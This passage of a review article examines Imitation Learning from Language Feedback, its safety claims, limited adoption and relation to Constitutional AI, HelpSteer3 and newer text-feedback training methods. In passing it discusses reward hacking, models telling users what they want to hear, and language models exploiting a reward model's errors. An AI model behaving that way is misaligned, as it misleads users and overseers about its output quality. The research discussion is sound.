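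The comparison with human repairs also favoured ILF in this respect. Annotators had repaired all 128 programs, but the researchers trained the competing model only on repairs for the 78 tasks where the refinement model had succeeded. Using the same tasks isolates the effect of the data's source, but it leaves out any benefit from training on the other 50 repairs.

The researchers admitted in their post that they had not demonstrated better sample efficiency. That admission is about reinforcement learning, while the paper's claim is about demonstrations, so the two don't strictly conflict. Neither supports a claim that ILF needs less human effort than learning from comparisons.

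### Is language feedback safer?

The researchers also argued that language feedback could make training safer. A model that learns from comparisons may pick up the wrong reason for a preference. If people reward an agent for reaching a goal that happens to be on the right, it may learn to run right instead. With written feedback, people can explain whether the goal or the direction mattered.

ILF loses part of written feedback's advantage over a comparison because it trains the model on the corrected summary without the comment. The training data then doesn't identify what made the summary good. If the correction added why someone quit their job, the model could learn to include such reasons, or just to write longer summaries.

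Another argument is that ILF supervises the process and not just the outcome. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which process-based supervision reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its score. Process-based supervision usually means feedback on the steps by which a model reaches an answer, but the researchers use the term more loosely, to mean that feedback shapes what each training step teaches. In both ILF studies, people criticised finished outputs, and in the code study the tests selected refinements purely by outcome. People could apply ILF to intermediate steps, but these experiments didn't.

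The researchers also suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be safer than maximising a reward, because it puts less pressure on a model to exploit errors in the reward, such as by telling users what they want to hear. They acknowledge that safety researchers disagree about this. A model trained to predict text might predict what a malicious AI would write, and ILF adds to that concern by training on AI-written text. They also warn that ILF may be unreliable where people cannot judge the outputs well enough to criticise them.

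Neither study tested these safety arguments. The closest test was the KL measurement, which the researchers made because earlier work on models optimised with comparisons had linked greater divergence from the original model to more undesirable behaviour. ILF looked worse on this measure than training on human summaries because it moved GPT-3 further from the original model.

Scheurer and colleagues give a divergence of 3.17 nats for best-of-64 sampling, using the formula log 64 − 63/64, and 1.10 nats for ILF. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the formula describes the effect of choosing among FeedME's summaries, while ILF's figure comes from unprompted text. The researchers say it is unclear whether the link between higher divergence and bad behaviour holds for language feedback, and they did not check whether the ILF model behaved any worse.

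## Why was ILF little used afterwards, and which of its ideas lasted?

Other researchers have tested ILF and used parts of it, but there is little public evidence that anyone outside the original group trained a released model with the full method. AI companies rarely publish complete training recipes, so some may have done so without announcing it. Papers such as *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) still cite the merged 2024 article, but a citation isn't evidence that anyone used the method. In published experiments, ILF mostly serves as a baseline for newer methods.

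### Who used ILF?

In *Reasons to Reject?* (December 2023), Xu, Cai and colleagues ran the most direct test of ILF, comparing it with their own method, CUT. They trained two 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, one plain and one already tuned for chat. The 1,317 training examples came from *Shepherd* (2023), in which annotators criticised model answers so that a model could improve them. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

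They also tried ILF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They treated the revised answer as preferred and the original as rejected. Another baseline, Hindsight, trains the model to produce the original answer given the request and the criticism.

| Method | Plain model, win rate (%) | Chat model, win rate (%) |
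|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.9 | 81.1 |
| ILF | 4.0 | 79.3 |
| ILF with DPO | 3.1 | 83.2 |
| Hindsight | 10.2 | 36.7 |
| CUT | 61.1 | 90.7 |

CUT trains a model on the criticism without any revision. It measures the probability the model assigns to each word of a flawed answer, first alongside the real criticism and then alongside false praise. If the criticism makes a word much more probable than the praise does, that word is probably part of the problem, and training makes it less likely.

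ILF does poorly in this table, but Xu and colleagues tested a weak version of it. The model in training wrote its own revisions, and their description includes no step for choosing the best of several. The ILF researchers had used a much larger model, or one specially trained for repairs, to write the revisions. Xu and colleagues suggest that ILF did badly with the plain model because it relies on the model to write good revisions.

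That explanation is weaker for the chat model, which could follow instructions and still got slightly worse with ILF. ILF did help on a separate summarization task, where it raised the plain model's overlap with reference texts from 10.9 to 25.4 on a standard measure, though CUT reached 39.9.

For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* project, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators to write feedback on model answers. Other annotators then edited some of the answers to address the feedback. The data contain feedback on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

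The team trained one model to write feedback and another to make edits. A third model drafts an answer to each request, the feedback model criticises it and the edit model rewrites it. In March 2025, this system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, using many drafts, comments and edits per request. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 90.4.

HelpSteer3 uses ILF's cycle of criticism and revision while people use the system, whereas ILF uses it only in training. NVIDIA's first edit model often learned to return the draft unchanged, because an edited answer repeats most of the original. The team had to train it further on pairs of good and bad edits. ILF avoids this problem because its last step trains the model without showing it the draft.

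### Why did RLHF keep its place?

The ILF researchers gave the main reasons in 2023, when they wrote that ILF could not yet serve as a "drop-in replacement" for RLHF. RLHF uses people's judgements to train a reward model, which can then score any number of new outputs, whereas ILF needs a new written comment on every output it learns from. The comparisons used in RLHF are also easier to collect. In the summarization study, they took annotators about a third as long as written comments. Since best-of-64 sampling with a reward model had also beaten ILF, developers had little reason to pay for the comments.

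The researchers thought that training a model to write the feedback might solve this problem. They were unsure whether its feedback would be good enough, and InstructGPT's weak comments in their code study gave them reason for doubt. Xu and colleagues soon had GPT-4 write the 1,000 new judgements that each extra round of their method needed, noting that human annotation can be very expensive.

Other explanations are plausible but inferred. DPO probably removed one of ILF's practical advantages. In early 2023, ILF replaced a reinforcement-learning stage that was hard to run with ordinary supervised training. A few months later, DPO offered nearly the same simplicity and worked with the cheaper comparisons that developers already had.

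Automatic checking probably reduced demand for written feedback on maths and code. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) write that reinforcement learning with such checks substantially improved models in these areas, because a program can grade answers cheaply and well. For code, unit tests can provide the reward, so developers don't have to pay an annotator to explain each bug.

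Better models may also have reduced ILF's need for human-written criticism, because models that use criticism well, as ILF requires, can often write it well too.

Several authors had moved to other organisations by early 2024, which may have ended the group's work on ILF. These moves seem a weak explanation for why nobody else adopted the method, since it takes only a few steps to implement.

### Did Constitutional AI come from ILF?

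The closest relative of ILF is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, between the first ILF paper and the two larger studies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful outputs. Instead, people wrote 16 principles, and a model applied them.

The first stage starts with a model trained only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it writes that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against breaking in. The model critiques and revises its answer four times, each time using a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model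 on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

They did this for 182,831 prompts, which comes to about 731,000 critiques. Model-written criticism made this scale possible, since people would have needed about 37,000 hours to write that many at the three minutes ILF's annotators took per comment.

In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles. Its choices, together with human comparisons of helpfulness, train a reward model for reinforcement learning. After the first stage alone, the model was more harmful than one trained by RLHF on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, but after the second stage it was less harmful. Anthropic therefore used the first stage, which resembles ILF, as preparation for reinforcement learning rather than as a replacement for it.

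Bai and colleagues also checked whether the critiques were necessary by asking the model to revise its answers without them. Critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, and the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. FeedME had also improved its summaries without any feedback.

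The ILF researchers later described Constitutional AI's first stage as a single iteration of ILF. The description is loose, because in that stage humans do not criticize each output and no rule selects the best revision. But both methods train a model to produce the revision directly, without the criticism in its prompt.

*Constitutional AI* cites the 2022 ILF paper as related work rather than as its source, listing it among three papers whose methods are "very similar to our supervised constitutional step". It credits Jared Kaplan with developing the main ideas in discussion with three colleagues. Ethan Perez, who worked on all the ILF papers, is also a co-author of *Constitutional AI*, which lists him among the people whose conversations helped develop its ideas. ILF could well have influenced Constitutional AI through him, but the paper does not establish that it did.

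### Training on second attempts

Written feedback attracted new interest in 2025 and 2026, usually with a model as the critic. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the new method closest to ILF. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempts a problem, a much larger Qwen model criticises the attempt, and the Llama model tries again. The Llama model is then trained to produce the second attempt on its first try, so that it learns to do as well without the criticism.

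Unlike ILF, this method also learns from failed revisions. It weights each second attempt by its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts at a puzzle are correct. Training then makes a correct second attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and an incorrect one less likely, with a weight of −0.25. ILF's code study fine-tuned only on correct revisions, which is equivalent to giving correct revisions a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0.

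The researchers compared the method with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that rewards each answer relative to others for the same question. The gains over GRPO were large on logic puzzles and small on maths. On puzzles about who is lying, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 5.8% to 37.3% with GRPO and to 80.2% with training on second attempts. On the maths benchmark MATH500, it rose from 37.6% to 52.6% and 54.8%, respectively.

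Training on second attempts worked less well when the researchers replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, so the content of the criticism mattered. Such a sentence is a fairer baseline than the shuffled comments in ILF's code study.

Song and colleagues also tested a baseline that they credit to the 2023 ILF summarization paper, in which the model imitates only correct second attempts. It did worse than their method on both the liar puzzles and maths, which they attribute to its learning nothing from failures. This is the closest thing to a recent test of ILF, but unlike in the published method, a model wrote the feedback, the imitation ran alongside reinforcement learning, and feedback continued throughout training.

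Song and colleagues' results are also relevant to the shortcut in ILF's derivation, which skips a correction by treating all refinements as about equally probable. They tried a related correction that divides the probability of a second attempt without the feedback by its probability with the feedback.

Small differences in word probability multiply over a long answer. If each of 200 words is 5% less probable without the feedback, the whole answer is nearly 30,000 times less probable. These ratios made training unstable even when the researchers capped them, and dropping the correction worked better. A shortcut like ILF's can therefore be sensible even if its underlying assumption is false.

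A second method in the same paper trains the model to predict the criticism as well as to solve the problem. The trained model scored 88.0% on the liar puzzles and 56.7% on MATH500. It can answer without first writing criticism, unlike the ILF variant in which GPT-3 had to write feedback before every summary.

### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model on written feedback without revising the answers. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, writes feedback on each answer. The researchers place that feedback before the original request and train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce the answer that received it. The model learns which answers go with which comments. To get a good answer later, the researchers put praise such as "Accurate and clear" before the request.

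The model here is conditioned on feedback, and it clearly learned to respond to it. On MATH500 it scored 68.5% when the researchers asked for an answer that would earn praise and 17.1% when they asked for one that would earn harsh criticism. The initial training raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks only from 27.0% to 28.8%. Further rounds, in which the model wrote new answers and received new feedback, raised it to 38.7%, about level with GRPO's 38.4%.

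The title overstates how far the method avoids numerical scores. Luo and colleagues chose one right and one wrong answer per question for the initial training, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise. Praise for conciseness also caused a problem in the further rounds. The model wrote shorter answers, was praised for their brevity and shortened them again, so the researchers removed comments about length.

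They chose a model as the critic because human feedback is costly and hard to standardise. Their main experiments don't include ILF. The closest available comparison is Xu and colleagues' test of Hindsight, which also conditions on feedback. Hindsight beat ILF on the plain model and did much worse than ILF on the chat model, but it was tested without the further rounds of feedback that produced most of the gain in the main experiments.

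### Storing written feedback in a reward model

Other recent work makes written feedback reusable, which ILF did not. Ye and Benton use written feedback to train a reward model, which can then score as many outputs as reinforcement learning needs. Eventually the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so its scores rise while the real quality of its outputs falls. The researchers then collect new feedback, update the reward model and continue training.

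Ye and Benton tested this on short stories by Qwen3-8B and research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5. Larger Claude models stood in for the human expert, writing detailed assessments with a score. As an upper limit, they trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments. Fine-tuning the reward model on written assessments achieved about 80% of the improvement from training directly on the scores for stories, with up to 20 times fewer assessments, and all of it for research plans, with ten times fewer.

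The written assessments helped here too. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores broke down within 200 training steps after every update, though it had as much data as the largest version with written assessments. Another version trained on the assessments without the scores did as well as one trained on both. However, these results come from only one or two runs of each method, and no human expert took part. The smallest version for stories still needed 3,000 assessments to start and 1,500 for each update, which would be a lot of work for a few human specialists.

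In *From Words to Rewards* (Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026), people wrote the feedback. Language models converted these comments into labels for individual situations in a task, and the researchers used those labels to train a reward model. They report better performance than their baselines with fewer interactions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, also use human comments, taken from HelpSteer3, but differently. Their reward model writes a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers usually train such models only on whether the choice is correct, and a model can guess correctly half the time. Even among strong models, the Alibaba team found that about 20–30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique. In one example, a model correctly prefers an answer about the French Revolution but calls both answers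 factually correct, missing errors that a human critic found in the one it rejected.

The team therefore gives a reward for the correct choice and a bonus if GPT-5-mini judges that the critique makes the same main points as the human one. Since few datasets contain human critiques, another model learns to predict the bonus for examples that lack them, so training on new data also benefits from the HelpSteer3 comments.

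The researchers report that their 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 64.8% accuracy with the bonus and 61.6% without it. But the seven benchmark scores they list for the version with the bonus average only 63.4%, so the gain looks closer to two points than three. They then used each reward model to train a language model. In comparisons judged by four other models, the language model trained with the bonus version won 52.3% and lost 39.4%, while writing shorter answers.
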